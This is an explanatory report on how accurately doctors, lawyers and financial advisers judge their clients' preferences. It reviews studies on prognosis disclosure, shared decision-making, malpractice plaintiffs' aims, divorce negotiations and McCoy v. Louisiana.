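Doctors' prescribing habits can also create the demand they later cite as a reason for prescribing. In London, 72% of patients in high-prescribing practices hoped for a prescription, compared with 63% in low-prescribing ones. Mangione-Smith notes that parents who expect antibiotics for a cold often report having received them for a similar illness before.

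Doctors sometimes prescribe unnecessary antibiotics even when they perceive no demand for them. In the Los Angeles study, children from the poorest families were about 24 percentage points more likely to receive antibiotics for a viral illness than children of middle-income white parents, although doctors were no more likely to think that the poorest parents expected them. Most of these families used busy clinics, and Mangione-Smith and colleagues suspect that doctors there found it quicker to prescribe than to explain how to treat a cold at home. Prescribing may not have saved time, however, since national data show that visits for colds and bronchitis were no shorter when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic.

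## How much patients want to know and to decide

Before doctors can find out which treatment patients prefer, they have to judge how much patients want to know about their illness and how much say they want in the decision. Doctors often guess badly here too. In a large Dutch study, oncologists' guesses about which patients wanted to hear their prognosis were hardly better than chance. Doctors have also misjudged how much say patients want, and on average only about 60% of patients report having the role they wanted. Training can lead doctors to involve patients more, but there is little evidence that it helps them match each patient's preference.

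### Who wants to hear the prognosis?

Van der Velden, van Laarhoven and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of patients with advanced cancer preferring not to know prognosis*, surveyed 524 patients at seven Dutch hospitals. All had incurable cancers with an expected median survival of a year or less. Each patient answered yes or no to whether they wanted to know how likely they were to die of the cancer within a year, and their 54 oncologists answered the same question about each patient. About 31% of the patients did not want to know, and 25% did not want even a general estimate of their life expectancy.

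The table shows the 518 cases with both answers.

| Oncologist's guess | Patient didn't want to know | Patient wanted to know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want to know | 81 | 153 | 234 |
| Wants to know | 80 | 204 | 284 |
| Total | 161 | 357 | 518 |

The oncologists were right in 81 + 204 = 285 cases, or 55%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, follows from the totals:

- Observed agreement is 285/518 = 0.550.
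- The chance that both answers are "doesn't want to know" is (161/518) × (234/518) = 0.140.
- The chance that both are "wants to know" is (357/518) × (284/518) = 0.378.
- Chance agreement is therefore 0.140 + 0.378 = 0.518.
- Kappa is (0.550 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518) = 0.066.

An oncologist who assumed that every patient wanted to know would have been right 69% of the time. When oncologists thought that a patient didn't want to know, they were right 35% of the time. That is only slightly more than the 31% of all patients who didn't want to know, and the difference could be due to chance. The physicians in SUPPORT were much better at predicting whether patients wanted resuscitation, with a kappa of about 0.37.

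The comparison is a little unfair to the oncologists, because they had to answer yes or no. About a quarter of the SUPPORT physicians' answers were "don't know", and an oncologist who had met a patient only once or twice might have given the same answer if allowed. Some patients also saw several doctors. The Dutch results therefore show that oncologists often didn't know what their patients wanted, but not that they were confident in their wrong answers.

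In nearly two-thirds of the mistakes, the patient wanted to know. An oncologist who acted on such a guess would withhold information the patient might need to refuse further chemotherapy or plan her last months. The opposite mistake is rarer but harder to undo, since a patient can't unlearn a prognosis. Both risks are good reasons to ask patients first how much they want to know.

A patient's characteristics are a poor substitute for asking whether they want the information. Van der Velden and colleagues found that 37% of women did not want it, compared with 25% of men, and that 44% of patients on their third or later course of drugs did not, compared with 22% of those on none. Patients determined to fight the disease were also less likely to want it. Age, religion and general optimism made no detectable difference. But most patients in every group compared wanted to know, so an oncologist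 relying on any one of these characteristics would do best to guess "wants to know" every time.

A wish not to know is also hard to fit into the definition of a preference diagnosis, which is about what a client would choose if fully informed. Nobody can test that wish by informing the patient. Yet the wish may rest on a misunderstanding. Among patients who thought it very unlikely that they would die within a year, 45% didn't want to know the risk, compared with 20% of those who thought it very likely. Some of the first group might have wanted the information if they had realised how much it could matter to their plans. Others may have been optimistic because they avoided bad news.

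A doctor can partly get round this by asking how much the patient wants to know now, and by discussing what she would want if her condition got worse, without giving her estimates. A yes-or-no question may also be too crude. Many patients who didn't want to know their risk seem to have been torn, since they agreed more with reasons for wanting complete information about their illness than with reasons for wanting limited information.

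### Guessing how far a patient wants to decide

*Do patients want to participate in medical decision-making?* (Strull, Lo and Charles, 1984), the classic study of how well clinicians judge both preferences, surveyed 210 patients with high blood pressure and their 50 clinicians. The clinicians underestimated how much patients wanted to discuss treatment in 29% of cases, overestimated it in 11%, and were right in 60% (kappa = 0.22). But they overestimated how many patients wanted to take part in decisions, believing that 78% did when only 53% did.

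The clinicians could have misjudged as few as 25% of individual patients, if they recognised every patient who wanted to take part, or as many as 69%. The 53% figure also depends on a broad meaning of "taking part". About 80% of the patients wanted the clinician to make the decision, so most of those who wanted to take part must have wanted a say while leaving the decision to the clinician.

Doctors may still overestimate how many patients want to make the final decision. In *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, 32% of physicians thought that patients with stable multiple myeloma preferred to make it themselves after considering the doctor's opinion, but at most 21% of the patients chose this. Half wanted to decide jointly with the physician, and another 29% wanted the physician to decide after considering their views. This study, too,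 compared physicians as a group with patients as a group.

Other doctors think patients are less keen to take part in decisions. In *The context influences doctors' support of shared decision-making in cancer care*, 45% of cancer doctors believed that more than half of their patients wanted to share responsibility for decisions, and fewer than 10% believed that most wanted to take the lead. The first figure was higher among specialists in breast cancer (53%) and urological cancer (55%). Patients' preferences might differ that much between specialties, but the doctors may also have been describing their own habits.

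Politi and colleagues warn in the BMJ that clinicians may assume older or less educated patients don't want to take part in decisions. The assumption has some basis. Brom, Hopmans and colleagues (2014) reviewed 44 papers in *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* and found that younger and better educated patients more often preferred an active or shared role. But a difference in averages is little help in judging what an individual patient wants, as the Dutch results on prognosis show.

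### Wanting a role and having it

Far more studies compare the role a patient wanted with the role she had. Most use the Control Preferences Scale, a set of five statements ranging from "I prefer to make the final treatment decision" to leaving all decisions to the doctor. Researchers usually group these into active, shared and passive roles. The patient picks a statement for the role she prefers and a statement for the role she had, and the researchers check whether the two match.

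The match rate measures whether patients got the role they wanted, but nobody records what the doctor thought they wanted. A surgeon who knows that a woman wants to share the decision may still make it for her because he is busy or thinks he knows best. Another may give her the role she wants only because he treats everyone the same way.

Researchers sometimes blur the difference between misjudging the role a patient wants and failing to provide it. Smits, Bryant and colleagues (2014), in *Tailored and Integrated Web-Based Tools for Improving Psychosocial Outcomes of Cancer Patients*, report that clinicians misperceive the role cancer patients want in about 58% of cases. One of their two sources is a 1997 Canadian study by Degner and colleagues. However, the match rate that Brom and colleagues take from that study compares the roles women wanted with the roles they had. The 58% may therefore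 include cases where patients did not get the role they wanted, as well as cases where clinicians misjudged it.

Of the 1,012 women with breast cancer in Degner's study, 22% wanted an active role in decisions, 44% a shared one and 34% a passive one, so a surgeon who shared every decision would have suited fewer than half of them. The table also includes two American studies of breast cancer surgery: Keating, Guadagnoli and colleagues (2002), *Treatment decision making in early-stage breast cancer*, and Janz, Wren and colleagues (2004), *Patient-physician concordance*.

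| Study | Women | Wanted a shared role | Had the role they wanted | Wanted more say than they had | Wanted less say than they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degner and colleagues | 1,012 | 44% | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| Keating and colleagues | 1,081 | 64% | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Janz and colleagues | 101 | 48% | 46% | 17% | 36% |

In Keating's study, 64% of women wanted a collaborative role, but only 33% reported having one. As many women had too much say as too little, so the gap doesn't show that surgeons were keeping decisions to themselves. Some women who wanted to share the decision probably had to make it alone.

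*Is There a Relationship between Shared Decision Making and Breast Cancer Patients’ Trust in Their Medical Oncologists?* reports that, of 29 patients who wanted to share the decision about chemotherapy with their oncologist, only five felt they had done so. Sixteen felt they had made the decision themselves, and eight felt the oncologist had made it.

Having too little say in a decision seems to matter about as much as having too much. Among the women in Keating's study, 83.5% of those who had the role they wanted were very satisfied with their treatment choice, compared with 72.9% of those who had too little say and 72.2% of those who had too much. However, a woman who is happy with her treatment may be more inclined to say she had the role she wanted.

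The share of patients who got the role they wanted in a decision also varies with when they were asked. In Brom's review it averaged 60% overall, 53% in studies that asked about the preferred role before the decision, and 63% in those that asked afterwards. Patients who answer afterwards already know how the decision went and may adjust their wishes to fit. The two sets of studies also covered different patients and decisions, so hindsight may not explain the whole gap. In most samples, patients who didn't get the role they wanted more often wanted a larger role than a smaller one.

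The myeloma survey suggests that doctors can overestimate how much control patients want and still give them less than they want. At the start of treatment, patients most often left all decisions to the physician (33%), although they most often preferred to decide together (45%). The physicians' beliefs concerned patients whose disease had since stabilised, so the comparison isn't exact. But if physicians had similar beliefs at the start, correcting those beliefs would not have given patients more say.

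### Training doctors, or telling them

The 2018 edition of a Cochrane review, *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care with their patients*, covers 87 studies published up to June 2017. Some tested training for professionals, some tested aids or lists of questions for patients, and some tested both. The table gives the effect on shared decision-making compared with usual care, in standard deviations, with the margin of error in brackets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

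| Intervention aimed at | Effect as rated by outside observers | Effect as reported by patients |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals only | 0.70 (0.21 to 1.19) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Patients only | 0.54 (−0.13 to 1.22) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Both | 1.10 (0.42 to 1.79) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.28) |

After professionals were trained, observers noticed a considerable change but patients noticed almost none. Trained doctors may go through the steps that observers score without making patients feel more involved. But the two results came from different studies, and the reviewers rated the certainty of all the evidence as low or very low. They concluded that it is uncertain whether any of these interventions work.

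Even a clear increase in shared decision-making would not show that doctors had become better at judging what patients want. A doctor who started sharing every decision would get higher scores from observers, but would be wrong for the one-third of women in Degner's study who wanted a passive role.

Bieber, Nicolai and colleagues (2016), in *How Does a Shared Decision-Making (SDM) Intervention for Oncologists Affect Participation Style*, analysed a German trial in which some doctors received 12 hours of training and used decision boards with their patients, who had breast or colon cancer. Only 8% of the trained doctors' patients said the doctor had made the decision, compared with 33% of the other doctors' patients. About 20% of all patients wanted the doctor to make it. The untrained doctors apparently made the decision too often and the trained ones not often enough, and the share of patients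 who had the role they wanted was almost the same in both groups (71% and 72%).

The training may have been worthwhile anyway, because the trained doctors' patients were markedly less anxious and depressed three months later. But 53 of the 86 doctors dropped out before recruiting any patients, which removes much of the benefit of random assignment. Bieber and colleagues attribute the unchanged match rate to doctors' reluctance to ask patients directly what role they want, although asking is one of the recommended steps of shared decision-making.

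A trial at the University of Utah tried telling surgeons what role their breast cancer patients wanted in decisions. According to the consent form, Matsen (2017), *An Intervention to Improve Decision Role Concordance amongst Newly Diagnosed Breast Cancer Patients*, a computer assigned women to one of two groups of 50. All the women stated their preferred role before their first consultation. In one group the surgeon learned the answer and briefly discussed it with the patient, while in the other the surgeon didn't know it. Afterwards, patients and surgeons both reported on the role the patient had played.

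This is the right experiment because it replaces the surgeon's guess with the patient's answer. If match rates still didn't improve, wrong guesses could hardly be the main problem. The trial finished in August 2017, but no published comparison of the two groups' match rates has been found. Its registration on trials.co, *Improving Decision Role Concordance in Newly Diagnosed Breast Cancer Patients*, lists one resulting paper, a 2020 study of the link between women's roles in the decision and the type of surgery they had.

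The trial could have detected only a very large effect. If half of the patients whose surgeons were uninformed had the role they wanted, about 77% of those whose surgeons were informed would have needed to have theirs for a trial of this size to detect the difference reliably. According to Matsen's protocol, only four surgeons took part. A surgeon who got used to discussing roles with one group might have started doing so with the other, which would have made the difference smaller.

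Brom's review includes four other randomised trials that reported match rates for each group, with mixed results. In the largest, by Davison and Degner, 80% of women in the intervention group had the role they wanted, compared with 66% of the control group. In a trial of men considering prostate cancer screening, the match rate was 69% with a brochure and 73% with a website, compared with 61% with neither. In the remaining two trials, the match rate was slightly lower with the intervention.

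### Do patients want a bigger role once someone offers it?

The role a patient asks for at the first visit may be a poor guide to the role she would want later. A patient who doesn't know there is a choice may ask the doctor to decide because she assumes there is one correct answer. In that case, giving her the role she asked for would count as a match but wouldn't reflect her informed preference.

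There is some evidence that patients want more say in a decision after discussing it with their doctor. *The Emotional Status, Attitudes in Decision-Making Process, and Their Impact on Surgical Choices in Korean Breast Cancer Patients* reports on 85 women who stated their preferred role before their first visit and again before their second. In between, they discussed surgery with the surgeon using a decision aid. The number who preferred a passive role fell from 32 to 23, and the number who preferred an active one rose from two to eight. There was no control group, so some women may simply have become more confident as the shock of the diagnosis wore off.

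The net change was also modest. After the discussion, nine fewer women wanted a passive role, but 23 still did. Preferences can also shift the other way. *Patients' preferences regarding shared decision-making in prosthodontic treatment* cites a study of 96 patients with severe gum disease, who wanted less autonomy after the diagnosis than at their first visit. A doctor therefore can't assume that a patient who wants him to decide would change her mind if she knew more.

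Some of these shifts may occur because patients never had one fixed preference. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, researchers asked people with advanced cancer to pick the card that best described the role they wanted. Almost all found it hard to choose and said they could imagine wanting different roles for different decisions. Similarly, many of the patients with high blood pressure in the 1984 study didn't want to choose the first treatment but wanted to help judge how well it was working. It therefore makes sense for doctors to ask again at each important decision, which takes them very little time.

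A patient who hands over the decision may still want to discuss it. In *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision‐making*, almost three-quarters of Chinese cancer patients strongly wanted information and deliberation, while nearly two-thirds had little wish to control the decision. A doctor who takes "you decide" to mean "don't tell me" would misjudge many of them. He would also lose his best chance to learn what they value, which he needs to know especially when he is choosing for them. For example, an oncologist whose patient asks him to decide about chemotherapy has to know how much nausea she would accept for another month of life.

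## Lawyers and what their clients want from a case

Professional rules let clients decide the purpose of a case, but lawyers also have to infer what their clients want. In a study of malpractice disputes in Toronto, most lawyers thought plaintiffs were suing for money, while nearly all the plaintiffs denied it. The gap is as wide as almost any in medicine, but the evidence is much more limited. The main studies of lawyers don't report how often a lawyer correctly predicts a particular client's answer, and some describe lawyers who knew what the client wanted and steered her towards something else.

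### The client sets the objectives

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which the states adopt with their own changes. Rule 1.2 requires a lawyer to "abide by a client's decisions concerning the objectives of representation" and to consult the client about how to pursue them. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

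The rule therefore protects a client's outcome preferences, such as a wish for an apology, as well as her treatment preferences, such as a choice to settle. If a client says only "I want to sue the hospital", her lawyer knows which course she favours but can't abide by her objective, because she hasn't told him what she hopes the suit will achieve.

### The Toronto malpractice study

In *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation*, Relis (2009) examined 64 disputes over deaths and injuries in medical care, using 131 interviews, questionnaires and observations involving plaintiffs, defendants, lawyers and mediators. She compared what each group said plaintiffs wanted from the legal system, sometimes within the same case and sometimes across similar cases.

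*It's Not About the Money!* (Relis, 2007) reports that most lawyers on both sides believed plaintiffs sued only or mainly for money. Virtually all plaintiffs insisted this was not so, and only a minority called compensation even a secondary aim. The plaintiffs wanted defendants to admit fault, explain what had happened, apologise and acknowledge the harm. They also wanted to prevent a recurrence and to see the defendants punished for their conduct. They gave these answers whether their cases had lasted months or years.

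The article's main finding is a contrast between groups, which doesn't show how often lawyers and plaintiffs agree, but such a large gap limits how often they could. Suppose that 10% of plaintiffs sue mainly for money and lawyers believe that 80% do. Even if the lawyers correctly identified everyone in the 10%, they would be wrong about another 70%, so they could agree with the plaintiffs in at most 30% of cases.

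However, some of these lawyers represented doctors or hospitals, and a defence lawyer who misjudges a plaintiff's motives hasn't misdiagnosed a client's preferences. The plaintiffs' own lawyers, who were judging what their clients wanted, did better. Many of them were somewhat aware of aims other than money, but they quickly translated those aims into money because they thought the legal system could provide nothing else.

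Relis nevertheless concludes that the plaintiffs' objectives remained invisible to virtually all the lawyers throughout their cases. This is hard to reconcile with her finding about the plaintiffs' own lawyers, unless they heard the aims early on and then stopped thinking about them. A lawyer who knows that a widow wants an explanation, but asks for damages because a court can award them, has set her wish aside rather than misread it. Listening better would not change what that lawyer does, though it would help one who never noticed what she wanted.

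Relis blames the system more than the individuals in it. A court will hear a grievance only if it fits a legal category, so the lawyer picks out the facts that bear on negligence and loss, and the two sides then argue about what the loss is worth. Legal scholars call this process dispute transformation. Lawyers also run businesses, and an apology earns nothing for a lawyer whose fee is a share of the compensation. By the time of a mediation, the plaintiff may be the only participant still thinking about anything other than how much will be paid.

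### How far to trust it

Reviewers were divided over Tamara Relis's *Perceptions in Litigation and Mediation*. Kay (2010) called it "profoundly astute" and praised its wealth of evidence. Dingwall (2012) found it a useful addition to research on mediation but thought the main findings familiar and the sample small. Relis observed only seven sessions and could not always interview the plaintiff or the doctor. Some specialist lawyers took part in several cases, so a few people's opinions may have counted heavily. Dingwall thought Relis treated most of her data with due caution but drew conclusions about gender that the data only thinly supported.

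The matching must also have been incomplete. Hearing from a plaintiff, the plaintiff's lawyer and a defence lawyer in all 64 cases would have taken 192 interviews, but there were only 131 interviews, questionnaires and observations. If each of these concerned one case, and every case supplied at least one, no more than 33 cases could have supplied all three accounts. Some of the material came from doctors and mediators, so the true number would be lower, unless single interviews with the specialist lawyers covered several cases.

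The plaintiffs' denials also call for some scepticism. A mother who sues over her child's death may not want to tell an interviewer, or herself, that she did it for money. A plaintiff can also sincerely say that a case isn't about money and still be unwilling to accept less. A discrete choice experiment could test this by asking plaintiffs to choose between, say, $100,000 with no admission of fault and $80,000 with an apology and a written explanation. Someone who took the larger sum might still value the apology and explanation, but at less than $20,000.

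Earlier surveys are more mixed on how much litigants care about money. *Civil Litigation from Litigants' Perspectives* (Relis, 2002), a review of research on individual litigants, cites two by the British legal scholar Hazel Genn. In the first, from 1995, fewer than half of malpractice plaintiffs said compensation was a "very important" objective. The second, from 1999, covered many kinds of legal problem, and respondents generally cared more about compensation or getting rid of the problem than about an apology. Among those with injuries, 37% gave compensation as their leading reason for acting, and none said an apology was their main aim. Only 20% of the cases in the second survey involved legal proceedings, so its respondents may have differed from people who sue.

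In another British survey, from 1995, a third of people with various disputes said money was what they wanted most. A lawyer who assumed this of everyone would have been wrong about two-thirds of them, but money could still have been the best single guess, because the rest may have been divided among several aims, such as an apology or preventing a recurrence. Together, the surveys suggest that lawyers are wrong to think injured people want only money, but also that the near-unanimous denials in Toronto aren't typical.

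Money can be a minor concern even in disputes that look purely financial. Relis's review describes a random sample of people who brought small claims in Manhattan, 38% of whom used the case only to express their feelings and never meant to reach court. It also mentions a woman who sued a repairman for $30 but had far more than that at stake.

### Steering the client

Asking a client about her aims may not be enough if they are not settled. According to Relis's review, people going through a divorce are often unsure of their goals, change their minds unpredictably and want their lawyers to help them work out their real interests. A lawyer who gives this help is partly creating the preference he is supposed to discover. If researchers later asked the client what she wanted, the lawyer's guess might look accurate because she had adopted his view.

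For *Law and Strategy in the Divorce Lawyer's Office*, Sarat and Felstiner followed one side of 40 divorces in Massachusetts and California over 33 months in the 1980s, taping about 115 meetings between lawyers and clients. Most often, the lawyer persuaded a somewhat reluctant client to try to settle. They discussed how the legal process works, then which issues to settle and which to fight, and finally how the client would have to behave to get a settlement.

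The paper follows one typical case. The client, whom the researchers call Jane Carroll, had moved out of the marital home so that mediation could go ahead. Her husband then hired a lawyer and obtained a court order barring her from the property before she had a chance to object. Carroll kept bringing up this order during a two-hour meeting with her own lawyer, who told her that such orders were very common and that the judge might have signed this one by accident while working through a stack of documents. A client who believes that courts work this way has less reason to expect vindication from one. Sarat and Felstiner argue that such descriptions prepare the client to decide about settlement.

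Carroll's lawyer knew what troubled her, because she told him repeatedly. His advice may have been good, since even her therapist had warned that contesting the order further might not be in her long-term interest. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a lawyer is informing a client or wearing her down. It is similarly hard to tell when a doctor responds to a patient's refusal by proposing more discussion.

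The recordings are better evidence of how lawyers steer clients than of how often they do it. Only slightly more than a quarter of the lawyers Sarat and Felstiner approached found a client willing to take part. The lawyers chose the clients, sometimes picking those who seemed less upset and avoiding any they considered "crazy", so the sample may have left out some of the sharpest conflicts over goals. It also included few of the most prominent divorce lawyers, although Sarat and Felstiner considered it fairly typical of the lawyers people of ordinary means consult.

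Douglas Rosenthal's *Lawyer and Client: Who's in Charge?* (1974) suggests that leaving everything to the lawyer can be costly even for clients who do want money. Rosenthal drew on interviews with 60 people who had made personal injury claims, and compared their settlements with independent experts' valuations. Clients who took an active part in their cases tended to do better than passive ones. Active clients may also have been better educated or more confident, so the difference might not be due to their involvement alone. Rosenthal also didn't test whether lawyers knew what the passive clients wanted. These lawyers may have understood that their clients wanted as much money as possible, but worked less hard for clients who didn't press them.

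Not every client wants a gentler process. Dingwall points to research by Gwyn Davis, mostly on family disputes, in which clients wanted their lawyers to act as their partisans. He thinks this challenges parts of Relis's argument. A lawyer who had read only the Toronto study might offer a conciliatory meeting to a client who wanted someone to fight for her.

### How lawyers and litigants judge an offer

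In *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (1997), the law professors Russell Korobkin and Chris Guthrie gave practising lawyers and people without legal training the same imaginary disputes, each with an offer to settle. They varied some details that didn't affect the financial value of a trial. For example, a landlord had failed to repair a tenant's heating, but only some participants learned that he had a good excuse. Laypeople who knew about the excuse were more willing to settle, but it made much less difference to the lawyers.

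The lawyers' answers were closer to the expected financial value of going to trial, which is the chance of winning multiplied by the likely award, minus the cost. If a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $30,000 and a trial would cost her $5,000 either way, the trial is worth

(0.5 × $30,000) − $5,000 = $10,000

If only the average financial result matters, a tenant who would win $10,000 on average by taking her landlord to trial should accept any offer above that. By this standard, she makes a mistake if she turns down $11,000 because he treated her with contempt. But it isn't a mistake if she would gladly pay $1,000 to hear a judge say that he was wrong.

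These experiments compared lawyers' answers with laypeople's, so they don't show whether a lawyer who gives the excuse no weight knows that his client will. The lay answers weren't always sensible. For instance, an unusually low opening offer could make people more willing to accept the same final offer. Korobkin and Guthrie argue that a lawyer should try to correct a client who has made a reasoning error, but should defer to one who simply values something other than money. That requires the lawyer to know why the client is refusing, and the experiments didn't test whether lawyers can tell.

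*What Do Litigants Really Want?*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, describes a 2018 study by Donna Shestowsky, another law professor, of how civil litigants with real cases choose between legal procedures. She asked them early in the case which criteria they planned to use, and after it ended which ones they had used. They answered in their own words. Both times, they mentioned their lawyer's advice most often, and cost and time were also common answers.

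Litigants who had planned to follow their lawyer's advice or reduce costs were more likely than others to say later that they had chosen a procedure for that reason, but those who had planned to save time were not. A lawyer who noted a client's criteria for choosing a procedure at the first meeting would therefore still need to ask again later.

Because lawyers' advice influences clients, a client's decision is poor evidence of what she wanted beforehand. Suppose a lawyer wrongly believes his client cares only about money and recommends a settlement. If she accepts because he recommended it, her agreement will seem to confirm his belief, and he will get no feedback to correct it. Shestowsky advises lawyers to find out a client's values and objectives before giving their own opinion.

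That advice is sensible, but Relis's study didn't test it or her two proposals for helping lawyers understand plaintiffs' aims. A suitable trial would be fairly simple. Clients would privately rank their aims at the start of a case, and their lawyers would record the ranking they expected. The researchers would then show the clients' answers to a randomly chosen half of the lawyers. The first step alone would give an agreement rate and a kappa, which can also be calculated for doctors' predictions about resuscitation from data published in 1995. The second step would show whether lawyers who know a client's aims pursue them.

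Such a trial may have only a modest effect, since physicians' practice hardly changed in SUPPORT even though a nurse had explored patients' wishes. Lawyers could also be hard to recruit. Sarat and Felstiner noted that legal sociologists were far behind their medical counterparts in studying conversations with clients, and blamed confidentiality, busy professionals and how hard it was to convince lawyers that the research was needed.

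### When the lawyer knows and overrides

In one criminal case, a lawyer knew what his client wanted and did the opposite. Robert McCoy was charged in Louisiana with murdering three members of his estranged wife's family and faced the death penalty. He insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and that admitting the killings was the best chance of saving McCoy's life. McCoy objected before the trial and again in court. English still told the jury that McCoy had killed the victims, and the jury sentenced McCoy to death.

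In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that McCoy must have a new trial. The majority held that a defendant has a constitutional right to insist on maintaining his innocence, and that his lawyer may not admit guilt over his express objection. The defendant doesn't have to show that the admission affected the verdict. The ruling gives constitutional force to the principle in Rule 1.2, though only for criminal defendants. The dissenting justices replied that McCoy's lawyer, English, had conceded only the killings and had still argued that McCoy lacked the intent required for first-degree murder.

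McCoy had told English exactly what he wanted, so better guessing would not have helped him. The majority explained why a defendant might reasonably refuse a strategy that could save his life. He might want above all to avoid admitting that he had killed members of his family, or he might prefer even a small chance of acquittal to a lifetime in prison. These are preferences about outcomes, and a lawyer can't tell from his experience of trials which of them his client holds.

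The case also bears on whether an expert may overrule a client based on what the client would want if fully informed. English could have argued that McCoy would have chosen differently if he had understood how strong the evidence was. Under the ruling, McCoy's express decision still prevailed.

A client who says nothing has less protection. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), another death penalty case, the lawyer explained a similar strategy to the defendant several times and got no response. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer didn't need express consent to go ahead. A lawyer with a silent client has to guess what the client wants, and the right recognised in *McCoy* does little for the client if the guess is wrong. These cases also can't show how often lawyers misread defendants, because a dispute like McCoy's reaches an appeal court only if the client objects.

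### Aims that a court can't serve

Lawyers can reply that they are right to discount aims the law can't serve. A court can award damages for malpractice, but it can't make a surgeon sincerely sorry. This reply has some support in the definition of a preference diagnosis, which concerns what a client would choose from the options that exist. If none of the options would bring an apology, wanting one can't help the client choose between them. Similarly, an oncologist doesn't misjudge a patient's preferences by leaving out a cure that nobody has discovered.

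Some scholars also doubt that courts should try to meet such needs. Dingwall complains that Relis hardly considers whether a public justice system can reasonably be expected to meet them. He cites a long tradition of scholarship holding that an impersonal process may help people settle by cooling their emotions. In *Remedies and Respect*, Bayefsky (2021) asks whether American federal courts may legitimately use remedies to satisfy a plaintiff's wish for respect, dignity or vindication, and analyses the conflicting answers.

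The options a lawyer can offer often differ in more than money. In a medical malpractice case, a settlement can include a meeting with the surgeon or a written explanation, neither of which a judge would normally order. A trial can end in a public finding of fault, which a confidential settlement can't provide. A complaint to the medical regulator may do more than a lawsuit to protect other patients. Two plaintiffs with identical injuries could reasonably choose different routes, so a lawyer needs to know more than what their claims are worth to advise either of them well.

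Legal rules and how lawyers use them also affect what clients can get from a case. The Toronto plaintiffs came to mediation hoping for an explanation and some regret or acceptance of fault, but they rarely received either. Defendants kept silent partly because their lawyers feared that the other side would later use any concession against them. Relis dismissed this fear, but Dingwall thought it realistic because skilled advocates can hint at evidence that they aren't allowed to present. In 2009, Ontario passed a law that prevents civil courts from treating an apology as an admission of fault. This removed some of the risk, though perhaps not the risk that advocates would hint at the apology.

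Even when an aim is out of reach, the lawyer can say so. Rule 1.2 allows a lawyer to limit what he takes on if the limit is reasonable and the client gives informed consent. He could tell a bereaved client that a lawsuit may bring her money but probably won't bring an apology. Some clients would sue anyway, and Relis's review notes that litigants often pursue cases even after hearing that they have little or no chance of winning. Others might make a complaint instead, or drop the matter. If the lawyer turns a client's wish into a claim for money without telling her, she can't make that choice, and she may realise only after winning that the case was never going to give her what she wanted.

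## Why the guesses go wrong

Professionals may misjudge what clients want for at least four reasons. They may not ask, they may assume that clients share their own wishes, they may reason differently when choosing for someone else than for themselves, and they rarely find out that they were wrong. Researchers have tested parts of each explanation, but few of the tests recorded a professional's guess about a particular client. The tests are therefore better evidence that a cause exists than of how many errors it produces.

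### Not asking

The best evidence on whether doctors ask comes from recorded consultations. *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda* (Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) analysed 112 American visits from trials of decision aids. In 40 visits (36%), the clinician invited the patient to explain why she had come, for example by asking "What is your main concern?" In 27 of those 40, the clinician interrupted the answer, after a median of 11 seconds. Only 13 of the 112 patients, including two of the 51 who saw specialists, were both invited to state their concerns and able to finish.

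The 11-second figure attracted most of the attention and some criticism. In *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, a letter to the same journal, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) pointed out that uninterrupted patients finished in a median of six seconds, so many of the interrupted patients should have finished before the doctor cut in. But that median comes from only 13 patients, many of whom may have said only that they had no concerns. The original study's researchers also counted an interruption only if it left the patient's statement incomplete.

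Interrupting patients may matter less than failing to ask about their problems. Singh Ospina and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 visits to a general medical clinic, which compared the problems patients listed afterwards with those their doctors listed. Doctors identified 85% of the problems when they let the patient finish, 82% when they interrupted, and only 59% when they hadn't asked in the first five minutes. The study didn't assign doctors to ask or not, so those who asked may also have been more attentive in other ways.

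A clinician can also know a patient's concerns without knowing her preferences. A specialist may learn from a woman or her referral that she came about her thin bones, but not whether she would accept a drug's side effects to avoid a fracture. More directly relevant evidence comes from recordings of 100 consultations about breast or rectal cancer, also cited by Singh Ospina and colleagues. Clinicians put the choice of treatment on the agenda in only three of them. A patient who doesn't know there is a choice is unlikely to volunteer a preference.

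Asking takes time, and visits in which the doctor asked lasted a median of 35 minutes, compared with 27 for the others. The question itself can't account for the eight-minute difference. Doctors may be more likely to ask when appointments are longer, or patients who are asked may raise more problems.

### Assuming that clients want the same

The easiest way for professionals to guess what a client wants without asking is to consult their own preferences. Psychologists call this projection. In *Do Physicians' Own Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment Influence Their Perceptions*, Schneiderman, Kaplan and colleagues revisited their earlier finding that physicians misperceive what patients want and substitute their own wishes.

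Doctors' own wishes may also affect the treatment they offer. *Influence of personal preferences for life-sustaining treatment on medical decision making* reports a survey of 471 American specialists in children's intensive care. The doctors said which life-sustaining treatments they would want for themselves, then considered an imaginary two-year-old whose spinal cord had been severed high in the neck. Their own preferences were significantly related to the aggressiveness of the options they offered. But the response rate was only 30%, and the doctors weren't asked what they thought the child's parents wanted.

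The largest study, *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), used records from four Canadian financial institutions, covering more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. It examined how much of each client's portfolio was in shares, which are riskier than bonds or cash. Advisers tailored their advice somewhat. The clients least tolerant of risk had 40% in shares on average, and the most tolerant had 80%. Yet risk tolerance, age, income, occupation and the other recorded traits explained only 13% of the variation between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 32%.

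Clients who like risk may choose advisers who like risk, so the researchers studied clients who had switched advisers. Their model allowed for every lasting difference between clients, recorded or not. Those differences explained 30% of the variation in clients' risk, and adding the adviser raised the figure to 45%. The adviser therefore matters even for the same client. These results also weaken the popular summary that a client's risk depends more on the adviser than on the client. The adviser explains more than clients' recorded traits do, but not clearly more than all the differences between clients.

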